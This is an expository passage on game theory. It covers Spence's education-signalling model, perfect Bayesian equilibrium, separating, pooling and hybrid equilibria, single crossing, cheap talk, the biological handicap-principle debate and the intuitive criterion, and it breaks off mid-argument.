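# Signalling games, and how they differ from mechanism design in which the designer moves first at a cost

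## What is a signalling game?

A signalling game models an encounter between two players, one of whom knows something the other does not. The informed player, the sender, acts first. The uninformed player, the receiver, observes the act, draws a conclusion about what the sender knows, and responds. Kreps and Sobel's survey of the field, *Signalling* (1994), gives many examples. The owner of a sound used car offers a warranty because the buyer cannot see that the car is sound. A plaintiff with a strong case holds out for a large settlement. A firm with low costs charges a low price to show potential rivals how hard it would be to compete with. A strong deer grows extra-large antlers, a handicap that a weaker animal could not bear.

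Mechanism design is a neighbouring branch of game theory in which one player, the principal, sets rules and the other players, the agents, respond to them. These rules, called a mechanism, determine the outcomes and payments that follow from whatever the agents report or do. In the textbook case the principal knows less than the agents, so the two kinds of model look easy to tell apart by whether the informed side moves first, as it does in a signalling game, or second.

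Mechanism design is harder to distinguish from signalling when the principal also publicly spends something before anyone else acts. Suppose a company installs an expensive monitoring system before it hires anybody. Like a sender, it has made a costly first move. The system may work simply by making shirking riskier, without anyone learning anything about the company. But applicants may also conclude that the company has had trouble with shirkers. Separating these effects requires stating the standard game exactly, then changing one assumption at a time.

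Economists' work on signalling began with Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which asked how education could inform an employer about an applicant even if it did nothing for the applicant's output. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to the economics prize that Spence shared, credits him with showing that informed people may have reason to take observable and costly actions to reveal credibly what they know. But the papers of the 1970s gave conflicting answers. Kreps and Sobel recount that when theorists wrote the models out as formal games in the 1980s, they traced the conflicts to unstated differences in the games that earlier economists had in mind.

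### The standard game

The game runs as follows.

1. Chance, which game theorists call "nature", draws the sender's type t from a set of possible types. A type is whatever the sender knows privately: the quality of a car, a worker's productivity. Both players know the probability p(t) of each type in advance. These probabilities are the prior.
2. The sender observes t and picks a signal s.
3. The receiver observes s, but not t, and picks an action a.
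4. The game ends. The sender gets a payoff u(t, s, a) and the receiver gets v(t, s, a).

Both players' payoffs may depend on all three things. In the used-car example, the buyer cares about quality, both sides care about the length of the warranty, which costs the seller more if the car is bad, and the buyer pays the seller the price. Battigalli (2025), in *Signaling Games and Equilibrium*, classes this as a "leader-follower" game, meaning one with two stages and one active player in each, and requires the prior to give every type a positive probability.

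A strategy in this game is a complete plan. The sender's strategy specifies a signal, or probabilities over signals, for every type, even though chance will draw only one type. The receiver needs the whole plan to interpret a signal. For example, a two-year warranty is good news about a car only if the owners of bad cars would have offered less. The receiver's strategy likewise specifies a response to every possible signal, including those that no one sends.

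A signal has to be something the sender can choose. Spence distinguishes signals, which a person can alter at some cost, from indices, such as age, which employers also observe but the applicant cannot change. He does not require the sender to intend to communicate, so a student who stays on for another year because graduates earn more is signalling even if she never thinks of it that way.

### A worker and her employers

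Most of what follows uses one example, adapted from Spence's. A worker's productivity θ is either 1 (the low type) or 2 (the high type), and a share p of workers are high types. The worker knows her productivity, but employers do not. Before she applies for a job, she chooses an amount of education e ≥ 0. Education costs her e/θ, so the low type pays e and the high type pays e/2. Spence counts time and mental strain as costs, along with fees. The example assumes for convenience that education adds nothing to output, so any reward for it must come from what employers infer.

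Employers see e and offer a wage w equal to the productivity they expect. If they believe the worker is a high type with probability μ, then

w = 2μ + 1(1 − μ) = 1 + μ,

and the worker ends up with w − e/θ. With no education on offer, employers would have only the prior to go on and everyone would earn 1 + p.

Spence's paper has a single employer and assumes that it pays the worker's full expected productivity. Competition between employers would justify this wage. Kreps and Sobel, writing about used cars, replace the receiver with two identical buyers who bid simultaneously. If one bids below the car's expected value, the other can gain by bidding slightly more, and a bid above it loses money on average, so both bid exactly the expected value. The game then has three players, which is awkward for a theory about two. Wolitzky (2024), in *Signaling Games*, uses the common shortcut of a single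 receiver, "the labor market", with payoff −(w − θ)², where w is the wage and θ is the worker's productivity. This receiver does best by setting w equal to the expected value of θ, which is the competitive wage.

With the cost e/θ, an extra unit of education costs the high type less, and the example depends on this difference. It is a simple case of the single-crossing condition, under which higher types need less compensation for sending higher signals.

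### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

The worker's best choice of education depends on the wages employers attach to it, those wages depend on what employers believe about educated workers, and the right belief depends on which workers choose education. An equilibrium is a set of plans and beliefs that are consistent with one another. The usual equilibrium concept for signalling games is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Tirole (1991) developed for a wider class of games in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*. Wolitzky remarks that the general definition can be tricky, but in a signalling game it reduces to three conditions.

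- Sender optimality: each type sends a signal that gives it the highest expected payoff, given how the receiver responds to every signal.
- Receiver optimality: after every signal, sent or unsent, the receiver takes an action that is best given some belief about the sender's type.
- Bayes' rule: after any signal that some type sends with positive probability, the receiver's belief follows from the prior and the sender's strategy.

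If σ(s | t) is the probability that type t sends s, the third condition says that the receiver's belief must be

μ(t | s) = p(t) σ(s | t) / Σ p(t′) σ(s | t′),

where the sum runs over all types t′. The numerator is the chance of meeting a type-t sender who sends s, and the denominator is the chance of meeting anyone who sends s.

Take 100 workers, of whom 40 are high types, so p = 0.4. Suppose all 40 high types choose e = 2/3, while each low type chooses e = 2/3 with probability one third and otherwise takes no education. About 20 of the 60 low types then turn up educated. An employer who meets an educated worker should believe that she is a high type with probability

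0.4 × 1 / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3.

The wage for e = 2/3 is therefore 1 + 2/3 = 5/3. Workers with no education are all low types and earn 1.

These plans form an equilibrium. A low type who gets the education nets 5/3 − 2/3 = 1, the same as she would earn without it, so she is willing to randomize. A high type nets 5/3 − 1/3 = 4/3, which is more than the 1 she would earn without it. No worker chooses any other amount of education. Suppose employers would believe that anyone who did was a low type. They would pay her 1, which she could earn with no education, so no worker gains by choosing one of those amounts.

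That last step was possible because the definition leaves some beliefs open. When no type sends a signal, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero, so the modeller has to supply an off-path belief, meaning a belief about the sender's type after a signal that never occurs in the equilibrium. The receiver's response must still be optimal given that belief. Nash equilibrium, an older and weaker notion, puts no limit on responses to unsent signals. Kreps and Sobel give the extreme case of a receiver who deters a signal by threatening to blow up the world if anyone sends it. The threat is never carried out, so it is allowed in a Nash equilibrium. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules it out because no belief about the sender's type would make blowing up the world the best response. However, employers may still assume the worst about a worker with an unexpected level of education and pay accordingly,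 and such pessimistic beliefs can support many different equilibria.

Employers don't need to calculate with Bayes' rule, because they can learn from experience. Spence describes this as a loop. Employers start with a belief about what education indicates and set wages by it. Workers choose their education in response to those wages, and employers hire them, find out what they can do, and revise the belief. In equilibrium, the next round of hiring gives employers no reason to change their belief. This process makes Bayes' rule plausible for signals that workers actually send, since employers get data on those. Off-path beliefs, which concern signals that no one sends, are harder to justify. If no worker has a particular level of education, employers get no experience that could correct a mistaken belief about it.

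### Separating, pooling and hybrid equilibria

Theorists sort equilibria by how much the receiver learns. In a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals, so the signal reveals the type completely. In the worker example, employers would pay 2 to the high types and 1 to the low types. For this to be an equilibrium, the education that high types get must cost low types enough that they would rather earn 1 without it than 2 with it.

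In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing and keeps its prior belief. In one such equilibrium, no worker gets an education and all earn a wage of 1 + p, or 1.4 if p = 0.4. Employers would not change their beliefs if they saw a degree, so nobody has a reason to get one. Spence points out that the outcome is the same as in a world without signalling, even though education is available as a signal.

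The calculation with 100 workers was a hybrid equilibrium, in which some type randomises between revealing itself and imitating another. Low types who skip education reveal their type, but employers can't distinguish those who get it from high types. An educated worker's chance of being a high type therefore rises from 0.4 to 2/3. With three or more types, an equilibrium can also be partly revealing without any randomising. Two types may share a signal while a third sends a different one, or the types may form several pools, each with its own signal. Wolitzky calls every equilibrium that is neither pooling nor separating "semi-separating".

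These labels describe equilibria, not games. The same workers and employers, with p = 0.4, can end up in any of the three equilibria. So the claim that education "signals" ability is incomplete unless it specifies which equilibrium the market is in.

### Costly signals, cheap talk and evidence

Education carries information in this example only because it is costly. If workers could simply say "I am a high type" for free, and employers paid more to those who said it, every low type would say it too, and employers would learn nothing from it. Economists call free, unverifiable messages cheap talk. Every cheap-talk game in the usual form has a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores the messages.

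*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still convey information when the two sides want roughly the same thing. In its model the sender's information is a number, and in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains it. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an action equal to the number, the sender wants an action 1/20 higher, and each side's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the actual action and the one it wants. Then the most informative equilibrium has three intervals, with breaks at 2/15 and 7/15. The receiver responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval, so the lowest two messages produce the actions 1/15 and 3/10. A sender whose number is exactly 2/15 wants the action 11/60, which is halfway between those two, and so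 is indifferent between the messages. More precise reports would not be credible, because the sender would always overstate the number. The most informative equilibrium can have more intervals when the two sides' interests are more closely aligned.

At the opposite extreme, the sender has verifiable evidence and can stay silent but cannot lie. Suppose workers have productivity 1, 2 or 3, and each has a free, unforgeable test certificate that proves it. Workers of productivity 3 show theirs. Employers then infer that workers who stay silent have productivity of at most 2, and less than 2 on average, so workers of productivity 2 show theirs too. Employers can now infer that anyone still silent has productivity 1. Every worker's productivity is therefore revealed, a result called unravelling.

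*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) covers cases between these extremes by letting the sender lie at a cost that rises with the size of the lie. Almost every type then exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts the claims, so a sender who told the truth would seem worse than she is. Low types still reveal themselves, but high types bunch together at the top of the scale, where there is no room left to exaggerate. This is also costly signalling, but the costs differ from those in Spence's model. In the simplest version of Kartik's model, telling the truth has the lowest cost, whereas in the worker example the lowest-cost choice for everyone is to get no education.

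### Changing one assumption at a time

The table below starts with the standard game, and each model under it changes at least one feature of that game. The most visible difference is the order of moves. In *Signalling* (Rasmusen, 2005), a worker who picks the signal before the employer offers a contract is signalling, and if she picks it afterwards the employer is screening her. A less obvious difference is commitment, the ability to fix a later action so that one cannot change it even when changing it would be beneficial. The receiver in the standard game has no such ability. Employers cannot promise to ignore a degree, because once they see it they will bid for the worker according to what they infer from it. The last column shows what the expense does. Education changes employers' beliefs, but a bond, which a player loses only by breaking a promise, can make the promise worth keeping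 even if the players already know everything about one another.

| Model | Who is informed? | Who moves first? | Who commits, and when? | Who pays? | What does the payment change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling game | Sender | Sender | Nobody | Sender | Receiver's beliefs |
| Screening | Agent | Uninformed principal | Principal, to a menu, before the agent chooses | Agent, through the terms chosen | Agent's incentive to pick one contract over another |
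| Informed principal | Principal, perhaps the agent too | Principal | Principal, to a mechanism, after learning its type | Often the principal | Beliefs, incentives or both |
| Sender who commits early | Nobody at first | Sender | Sender, to a rule for revealing information, before learning its type | Perhaps nobody | The rule can change beliefs without any payment |
| Costly move without private information | Not the designer | Designer | Designer, through the move itself | Designer | Later incentives |

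## When can a costly signal reveal the sender's type?

A level of education separates the two types only if it is too costly for low types to copy and still worth the cost to high types. Spence worked out which levels meet both conditions by assuming what employers believe and then checking whether a round of hiring would confirm those beliefs.

### Beliefs that survive a round of hiring

Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least e* of education is a high type and anyone with less is a low type. They will offer a wage of 2 to workers with at least e* and a wage of 1 to everyone else. A worker who gets some education but less than e* bears a cost without raising her wage above 1, and education beyond e* adds to her cost without raising her wage above 2. So every worker chooses between no education at a wage of 1 and e* at a wage of 2. Employers' beliefs are correct if low types choose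 no education and high types choose e*.

Many thresholds fail this test. In the market with 40 high types among 100 workers, if e* = 0.5, a low type can raise her wage by 1 at a cost of 0.5. Everyone therefore gets the education, and employers who are paying 2 per worker find that the average worker produces 1.4. If e* = 2.5, the education would cost even a high type 1.25 for a raise of 1, so nobody gets it, and employers find that the workers they took for low types also produce 1.4 on average. In both cases employers have to revise their beliefs. If e* = 1.5, the education costs a high type 0.75 and would cost a low type 1.5, so only high types get it, and both groups are as productive as employers expected. Spence calls beliefs that are borne out in this way self-confirming.

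Education can work as a signal even if employers don't think it makes anyone more productive. In *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, Autor imagines telling employers that education is useless. They would have no reason to change the wages they pay, because workers with e* would still produce 2 and workers without it would still produce 1.

### From 1 to 2

Two inequalities determine which thresholds let the signal reveal the sender's type. Economists call them incentive constraints because each ensures that one type doesn't prefer the other type's choice.

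- The low type must prefer a wage of 1 with no education to a wage of 2 with e*: 1 ≥ 2 − e*, so e* ≥ 1.
- The high type must prefer a wage of 2 with e* to a wage of 1 with no education: 2 − e*/2 ≥ 1, so e* ≤ 2.

Any education level from 1 to 2 therefore separates the types, though Spence leaves out the endpoints. At exactly 1 the low type is indifferent about copying, and at exactly 2 the high type is indifferent about getting the education, so separation at those points depends on what the indifferent workers choose.

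The arrangement with the lowest threshold, e* = 1, is called the least-cost separating outcome, or the Riley outcome, after the economist John Riley. Employers learn nothing more from a higher threshold, and high types have to spend more to meet it. The threshold can still stay at, say, 1.8 if employers assume that a worker with 1.2 is a low type.

Spence uses this range to show that two groups can differ in schooling and pay without any difference in ability, cost or taste. If men and women have the same share of high types and the same costs of education, sex carries no information about productivity. But employers can see an applicant's sex, so they can hold different beliefs about education for men and women. In Spence's example, the threshold is 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women, so a high-type man nets 2 − 0.55 = 1.45 and an equally productive woman nets 2 − 0.95 = 1.05. The employers need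 not be prejudiced, and every prediction they make about an applicant is correct. Nothing in the model lowers the women's threshold, because employers learn only from the women they hire. Spence presents this as a logical possibility, not as a finding about actual labour markets.

### Single crossing

The range exists because education costs the two types different amounts. Spence also solves a slightly more general version in which a unit of education costs the low type a₁ and the high type a₂. The same two constraints then give

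1/a₁ ≤ e* ≤ 1/a₂.

In the worker example a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1/2, which gives the range from 1 to 2. If the two costs are equal, the range shrinks to a single point. Low and high types then face the same costs and wages, so whatever is best for one is best for the other. At that single point everyone is indifferent between getting the education and not getting it, so separation would require every high type and no low type to get it. For practical purposes, education cannot reveal a worker's type in this market, however much it costs.

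The general condition concerns how much extra pay a worker needs to accept extra education. Write her payoff as u(e, w, θ), which falls with education e and rises with the wage w. The wage increase that would just compensate her for a small increase in education, per unit of education, is

m(e, w, θ) = −(∂u/∂e) / (∂u/∂w).

Preferences satisfy single crossing if the higher type needs less compensation for more of the signal, so that m(e, w, θ′) < m(e, w, θ″) whenever θ′ > θ″, at every combination of e and w. The name comes from a graph with education on the horizontal axis and the wage on the vertical axis. An indifference curve joins the combinations that a worker finds equally good, and m is its slope. If the high type's curves are flatter everywhere, each can cross any of the low type's curves at most once. In the worker example m = 1/θ, so the curves are straight lines with a slope of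 1 for the low type and 1/2 for the high type. Riley (2001), in *Silver Signals*, calls the property "absolutely central" to models of informational asymmetry.

If a wage and an education level leave a low type exactly indifferent between taking them and staying uneducated, a high type strictly prefers to take them, because high types need less compensation for education. Employers can then ask for slightly more education at the same wage, and only high types will accept.

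Since m is a ratio, a signal can also work because honest senders gain more from it, even if it costs every type the same. Suppose every worker pays e for education, but a high type values each unit of wages twice as much as a low type does, so that a worker's payoff is θw − e. This equals θ(w − e/θ), which is θ times the payoff in the original example. Multiplying a worker's payoff by a positive constant doesn't change her choices, so the separating range is again 1 to 2.

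Autor suggests that education is less costly for productive workers because able people find studying less of a strain and win more scholarships. Whether these reasons apply depends on the job. Spence notes that the cost of a signal may fall with one kind of ability and be unrelated to another, in which case the same degree informs some employers but not others.

Single crossing is not quite enough for separation, because there may be no available signal that is worth sending for high types but not for low types. Spence considers education that comes only in amounts of one or three units. Three units would cost a high type 1.5 for a raise of 1, while low types would lose nothing by copying one unit. Education may also stop being a signal if it raises output a lot relative to its cost, because then everyone gets plenty of it.

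### A continuum of types

Workers rarely fall into just two types, so suppose that θ can be any number from 1 to 2 and that education still costs e/θ. In a separating equilibrium, each type chooses a different amount of education and earns what she produces. The wage schedule w(e) that supports this equilibrium follows in four steps.

1. A worker of type θ chooses e to maximise w(e) − e/θ. At her best choice, a little more education would raise her wage by exactly what it costs her, so w′(e) = 1/θ.
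2. Employers can infer her type from her education and pay her accordingly, so w(e) = θ. Substituting w(e) for θ in the condition from step 1 gives w′(e) = 1/w(e).
3. Multiply both sides by w(e) to get w(e)w′(e) = 1. The left side is the derivative of w(e)²/2, so integrating gives w(e)² = 2e + C, where C is a constant.
4. The lowest type gets no education. Employers will identify her correctly, and they could not think any worse of her if she saved her money. So w(0) = 1, which makes C = 1.

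The wage schedule is therefore

w(e) = √(1 + 2e).

The wage schedule rises until e = 1.5, where the wage reaches 2, the most that any worker produces. Beyond that point, employers have no reason to pay more. The schedule gets flatter as e rises, while each worker's cost per unit stays the same, so the condition in step 1 identifies her best choice rather than her worst.

Solving the formula for education shows that type θ gets (θ² − 1)/2 units. A worker of type 1.5 gets 0.625 units, which cost her about 0.42, so she nets about 1.08 from her wage of 1.5. If she copied type 2, her education would cost 1 and her wage would be 2, so she would net only 1. She would also net 1 with no education.

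Type 2 now needs 1.5 units of education, where 1 unit was enough when there were only two types. She now has to deter type 1.99 rather than type 1, and type 1.99 already gets enough education to deter type 1.98, and so on down to the lowest type. Because there are no gaps between the types, there is only one separating outcome, rather than the range that was possible with two types.

### Who would gain from a ban?

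With two types, the best case for signalling is the least-cost separating outcome, in which high types net 2 − 1/2 = 1.5 and low types net 1. If a law banned workers from using education as a signal, everyone would earn 1 + p. Low types would always gain from the ban, and high types would gain if 1 + p > 1.5, that is, if more than half of all workers are high types.

With p = 0.4, each high type would lose 0.1 from the ban and each low type would gain 0.4. Among 100 workers, the 40 high types would lose 4 in total and the 60 low types would gain 24. The net gain of 20 equals the high types' total spending on education, 0.5 each, which had added nothing to output.

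With p = 0.9 the ban would benefit everyone. In a group of a hundred workers, the ninety high types each spend 0.5 on education to distinguish themselves from the other ten, and end up with 1.5 instead of the 1.9 they would get under the ban. But a high type who skipped education by herself would do even worse, because employers would take her for a low type and pay her 1. The amount of education needed for separation doesn't fall as low types become rarer, because it depends on how tempted each low type is to imitate a high type.

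These figures assume the lowest threshold. For any separating level e*, high types do better than without signalling only if 2 − e*/2 > 1 + p, or e* < 2(1 − p). With p = 0.4 the limit is 1.2, so high types also lose from most of the separating equilibria. For general costs a₁ and a₂, Spence shows that some separating equilibrium benefits high types only if the share of low types exceeds a₂/a₁. When the signal's cost to high types is lower relative to its cost to low types, high types can therefore make up a larger share of the population and still benefit from signalling.

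Having many types can make matters worse. On the schedule √(1 + 2e), a worker of type θ nets θ/2 + 1/(2θ), which is at most 1.25. If workers are spread evenly between 1 and 2, a ban would give each of them 1.5, so even the most productive would be better off. Without the ban, they spend an average of about 0.40 each on education, or 27% of what they produce.

Spence accepts that sorting people is useful because it gets the right workers into the right jobs, but says that signalling should be compared with whatever other ways of sorting a society actually has. The example assumes that sorting has no such benefit. Suppose instead that a high type would produce 2 + b in a special job, and that a low type would do it so badly that employers never fill it at random. Educated workers now earn 2 + b, which gives low types more reason to copy them, so separation requires 1 + b units of education,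 at a cost to each high type of (1 + b)/2. The extra output b exceeds this cost only if b > 1. Better sorting must therefore raise a high type's output by more than half before signalling produces a net gain, because the higher wage also increases the education needed for separation.

### The cost of faking it

The minimum of 1 unit came entirely from the low type's constraint, so it does not depend on the high type's cost. Suppose a unit of education costs the high type k instead of 1/2, while the low type's cost stays at 1. The least-cost separating outcome still has 1 unit of education, and the high type bears a cost of k. If k = 0, the signal costs nothing to everyone who sends it, but it still reveals the sender's type because a low type who sent it would bear a cost of 1. If high types enjoy their first unit of education, sending the signal makes them even better off. As the earlier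 case with equal costs showed, a signal can also be very costly for everyone and reveal nothing. Whether a signal is honest depends on how the cost to a would-be imitator compares with what she would gain by sending it.

Biologists argued over this point for decades. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that displays such as the peacock's train evolved because they endanger their owners, so that a male who survives with one demonstrates his quality. He later extended this into a "handicap principle", which held that all biological signals must be costly, even wasteful, to be reliable. Most theorists were sceptical until Alan Grafen published a model in 1990. In it, males know their own quality, females see only how much each male advertises, and advertising reduces a low-quality male's survival more than a high-quality male's. In equilibrium, better males advertise more. Grafen took this to vindicate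 Zahavi and concluded that honest signalling requires waste. John Maynard Smith, until then a leading critic, apologised to Zahavi at a meeting of the Royal Society.

Penn and Számadó argue in *The Handicap Principle* (2019) that Grafen misread the model. They point out that it is nearly identical to the earlier models of Spence and Riley, and that its signals are honest because the marginal cost of signalling differs between good and poor males, not because of the cost that good males incur. They credit Hurd (1995) and Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), among others, with showing that the costs honest signallers incur in equilibrium are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty.

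In an older model by Magnus Enquist, two animals want the same resource. Each privately knows whether it is weak or strong, and each can give one of two displays. A weak animal that gives the "strong" display may frighten off another weak one and take the resource, but it may also end up fighting a strong opponent. If that fight would hurt it more than the bluff is worth, weak animals display honestly, even though neither display is costly.

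Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, gave a general proof for games in which quality varies continuously. They start from the benefit a signaller gets from a resource, such as food from a parent. They then ask what costs or benefits of signalling, which they call a trade-off function, would make it best for the signaller to request exactly the amount that the receiver wants to give. Near the honest equilibrium this function has three parts that matter:

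- a constant, which is what an honest signaller of a given quality pays or gains;
- a slope, which must offset the benefit of asking for slightly more;
- a curvature, which must make any departure from the honest request a loss.

When costs and benefits are added together, honesty restricts only the slope and curvature of the signal's cost function, so the constant term can be a cost, zero or a benefit. When they are multiplied, as survival and mating success are, the constant, slope and curvature are no longer independent, but an honest signal can still be free or beneficial to the sender.

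If an animal gains or loses the same amount whatever it signals, that amount cannot affect which signal it prefers, just as a gift to every high-type worker would not change how much education she gets. More usefully, the paper explains where Grafen's costs came from. Models like his assume that the cost of a signal rises steadily with its intensity, and that the lowest-quality individuals send no signal and bear no cost. Together, these assumptions mean that anyone who sends a signal bears a cost. The worker example makes the same assumptions, which is why its high types bear a cost. These assumptions describe particular signals and may often be realistic, but honesty does not require them.

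Maynard Smith's game gives the older view some support. In it, a child can signal its need to a parent, and complete honesty requires a fairly costly signal. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (2015) grants that models of this kind show how costs can stabilise communication, but not that they actually do. Partial honesty can require a less costly signal. In the hybrid equilibrium of the worker example, the educated workers have only 2/3 of a unit of education, less than separation requires.

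The disagreement is also partly about what "handicap" means. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage, 2022) describes the handicap hypothesis as the view that signals impose survival costs which high-quality individuals can bear more easily. This definition is already close to single crossing, and the critics accept the mathematics of that. They dispute the stronger claim that the signal works because its honest sender wastes something.

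Measuring a signal's cost to honest animals does little to show whether cost keeps the signal honest. Számadó and colleagues cite studies in which the peacock's train did not hinder movement, and in which males with longer trains took off faster. These findings count against the claim that the train burdens the males who have it, but they don't show what a sickly male would suffer by growing one, which is the cost that would keep him honest. The same problem arises with begging in young birds. In *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* (2025), chicks that begged at higher rates than those in 83% of previous studies suffered no harm to their health. But as the paper notes, the cost may appear only when chicks beg dishonestly, and a chick that has eaten enough doesn't beg voluntarily.

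Begging may reveal hunger even without a cost difference. A hungry chick gains more from a mouthful of food than a full one does, so begging hard can be worthwhile only for the hungry chick even if it tires both equally. The same reasoning applies to the worker who values wages more. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, therefore propose to explain honesty by differences in trade-offs, meaning what each individual gains and gives up by signalling more. This trade-off is very nearly the slope m. They call such differences both necessary and sufficient for honesty where interests conflict. The differences are not always sufficient, though, because in Spence's case of education in lumps the types faced different trade-offs and still had no usable signal.

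The theory also implies that deception should spread when imitators no longer have more to lose than honest signallers. *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the institute of one of the theory's proponents, gives the example of animals that display more intensely when they are close to death. A dying animal has little future survival to lose, so the usual restraint on its display is mostly gone.

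### When indifference curves cross twice

Single crossing is a strong assumption because it has to hold at every level of the signal. *Signaling under Double-Crossing Preferences* (Chen, Ishida and Suen, 2022) studies senders for whom it holds at low levels and reverses at high ones. The higher type needs less compensation than the lower type for sending more of the signal up to some level, and more compensation beyond it. An indifference curve of the higher type can then cross one of the lower type's twice.

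The leading example adds a test. A worker chooses a costly signal *a* and then takes the test, which better workers are more likely to pass. Workers who pass get a promotion with a fixed reward, while those who fail lose their jobs and have to rely on their reputation, which the signal can improve. Better workers find the signal easier to send, but they are less likely to need it because they are more likely to pass.

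Which of the two effects is larger can depend on the level of the signal, a. Suppose the signal costs a worker of type θ a/θ + a²/2, and workers of types 1 and 2 pass with probabilities of 20% and 40%, so a reputation matters to them with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. If outside pay equals reputation, the rise in reputation that compensates for a small increase in the signal, per unit of increase, is (1 + a)/0.8 for type 1 and (1/2 + a)/0.6 for type 2. At a = 0 these are 1.25 and 0.83, so the better worker is more willing to increase the signal. At a = 1 both are 2.5. At a = 2 they are 3.75 and 4.17, so the weaker worker is more willing.

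With a continuum of types, Chen and colleagues find that equilibria under double crossing that survive a standard refinement share a common structure. Types below some threshold separate, as they would under single crossing. Types above it share signals in pairs, or in pairs of intervals, and there is a gap between their signals and those of the lower types. Within the upper group, the signal can rise with type and then fall, so that the best workers send the same moderate signal as workers well below them, while those in between send the largest. A related behaviour is countersignalling, in which the best types hold back along with the worst.

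Workers pool here even though, unlike the high types in Kartik's model of costly lying, they could always send a larger signal. The best workers choose not to because the test will probably show how good they are. An employer in such a market can't assume that a larger signal indicates a better worker, and a moderate signal may come from either of two quite different types of worker.

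## Why are there so many equilibria, and how do refinements choose?

If employers believe that a worker with 1.2 units of education is a low type, the separating threshold can stay at 1.8. Similar beliefs support many other equilibria. Suppose employers assume that any worker with an unexpected amount of education is a low type, and pay that worker 1. A worker who departs from the equilibrium then does best by getting no education and earning 1. So any arrangement is an equilibrium if it gives both types at least 1 and neither type prefers some other amount of education that workers actually get.

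### From pooling to separation

If all workers pool at ê units of education, employers keep their prior and pay 1 + p. Each type has to net at least 1.

- For the low type, 1 + p − ê ≥ 1, so ê ≤ p.
- For the high type, 1 + p − ê/2 ≥ 1, so ê ≤ 2p.

The low type's limit is lower, so workers can pool at any level from 0 to p. For example, if p = 0.4, everyone might get 0.3 units of education. Low types would then net 1.1 and high types 1.25, although all of them would net 1.4 if nobody got any. If only one worker skipped education, she would earn only 1.

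Hybrid equilibria fill the gap between pooling and separation. Suppose all high types get ê units, while some low types get ê and the rest get none. Low types must be indifferent between the two, so if employers believe that an educated worker is a high type with probability μ, then 1 + μ − ê = 1, and μ = ê. Let q be the share of low types who get the education. Bayes' rule requires

ê = p / (p + (1 − p)q), so q = p(1 − ê) / ((1 − p)ê).

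This gives a share between 0 and 1 for every ê between p and 1. With p = 0.4, a third of low types get the education if ê = 2/3, as in the earlier example, and two thirds get it if ê = 0.5. The share rises towards 1 as ê falls towards p, where the equilibrium becomes pooling. As ê rises towards 1, fewer low types get the education, and the equilibrium becomes the least-cost separating outcome when none do.

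High types can also split between two education levels. With p = 0.4, suppose half the high types get 1.5 units of education and the other half get none, like the low types. The uneducated group then has 20 high types for every 60 low types, so each worker in it earns 1.25. An educated high type also nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so high types are willing to do either.

| Equilibrium | Education of high types | Low type nets | High type nets |
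|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | ê from 0 to p | 1 + p − ê | 1 + p − ê/2 |
| Hybrid in which low types divide | ê between p and 1 | 1 | 1 + ê/2 |
| Separating | ê from 1 to 2 | 1 | 2 − ê/2 |

With p = 0.4, employers may therefore learn everything or nothing about workers' types, and high types may get a net payoff anywhere from 1 to 1.5. The model predicts very little until the modeller restricts off-path beliefs.

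Kreps and Sobel describe the receiver in such equilibria as one who "threatens with beliefs". Unlike a threat that the receiver would never want to carry out, a wage of 1 is a sensible response if the worker really is a low type. Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, is meant to restrict such beliefs by supposing that players make small mistakes. Every signal then occurs with positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines the receiver's beliefs after each one. The equilibrium beliefs must be the limit of these beliefs as the mistakes become rarer.

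In a signalling game, this requirement excludes nothing, because the modeller may choose which type makes mistakes more often. Suppose a low type gets 1.2 units by mistake with probability one in a thousand, and a high type with probability one in a million. With p = 0.4, the probability that a worker with 1.2 units is a high type is then about 1 in 1,500. If the high type's probability of a mistake is always the square of the low type's, then as both probabilities approach zero, employers become certain that such a worker is a low type.

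### The intuitive criterion

MIT lecture slides on refinements (2024) contrast two ways to interpret a surprising move. Under backward induction, players assume that others will act rationally from now on, whatever they have done so far, which makes sense if the surprise was a mistake. Under forward induction, players look for a rational explanation of the surprise itself. A worker with 1.2 units has spent money and time on them, so employers might ask which type could have hoped to gain.

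Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, made this question into a test, the intuitive criterion. It works as follows.

1. Take an equilibrium and note the payoff u*(t) that each type gets in it.
2. Choose a signal s that no type sends.
3. For each type, find the most it could get by sending s if the receiver responded optimally to some belief, however flattering. Strike out every type for which even this is less than u*(t).
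4. If any types remain, restrict the receiver to beliefs about those types alone, and list its best responses to all such beliefs.
5. If some remaining type would get more than u*(t) under every response on the list, reject the equilibrium. Otherwise, go back to step 2 and try another signal.

An equilibrium passes if no unsent signal leads to its rejection. In symbols, let BR(S, s) be the receiver's best responses to s under all beliefs that put probability one on the set of types S, and let T be the set of all types. Step 3 strikes out the set

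B(s) = {t : u(t, s, a) < u*(t) for every a in BR(T, s)},

and the equilibrium fails if some type t outside B(s) has u(t, s, a) > u*(t) for every a in BR(T \ B(s), s).

Cho and Kreps explained the idea with an imaginary speech, in which a worker whose education surprises employers might tell them, "You should believe that I am a high type, because a low type could not have gained from choosing this level of education even if you had believed she was a high type."

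In the equilibrium where nobody gets an education, everyone nets 1 + p. A worker who got e units of education could earn a wage of at most 2.

- A low type would net at most 2 − e, which is less than 1 + p if e > 1 − p.
- A high type would net 2 − e/2, which is more than 1 + p if e < 2(1 − p).

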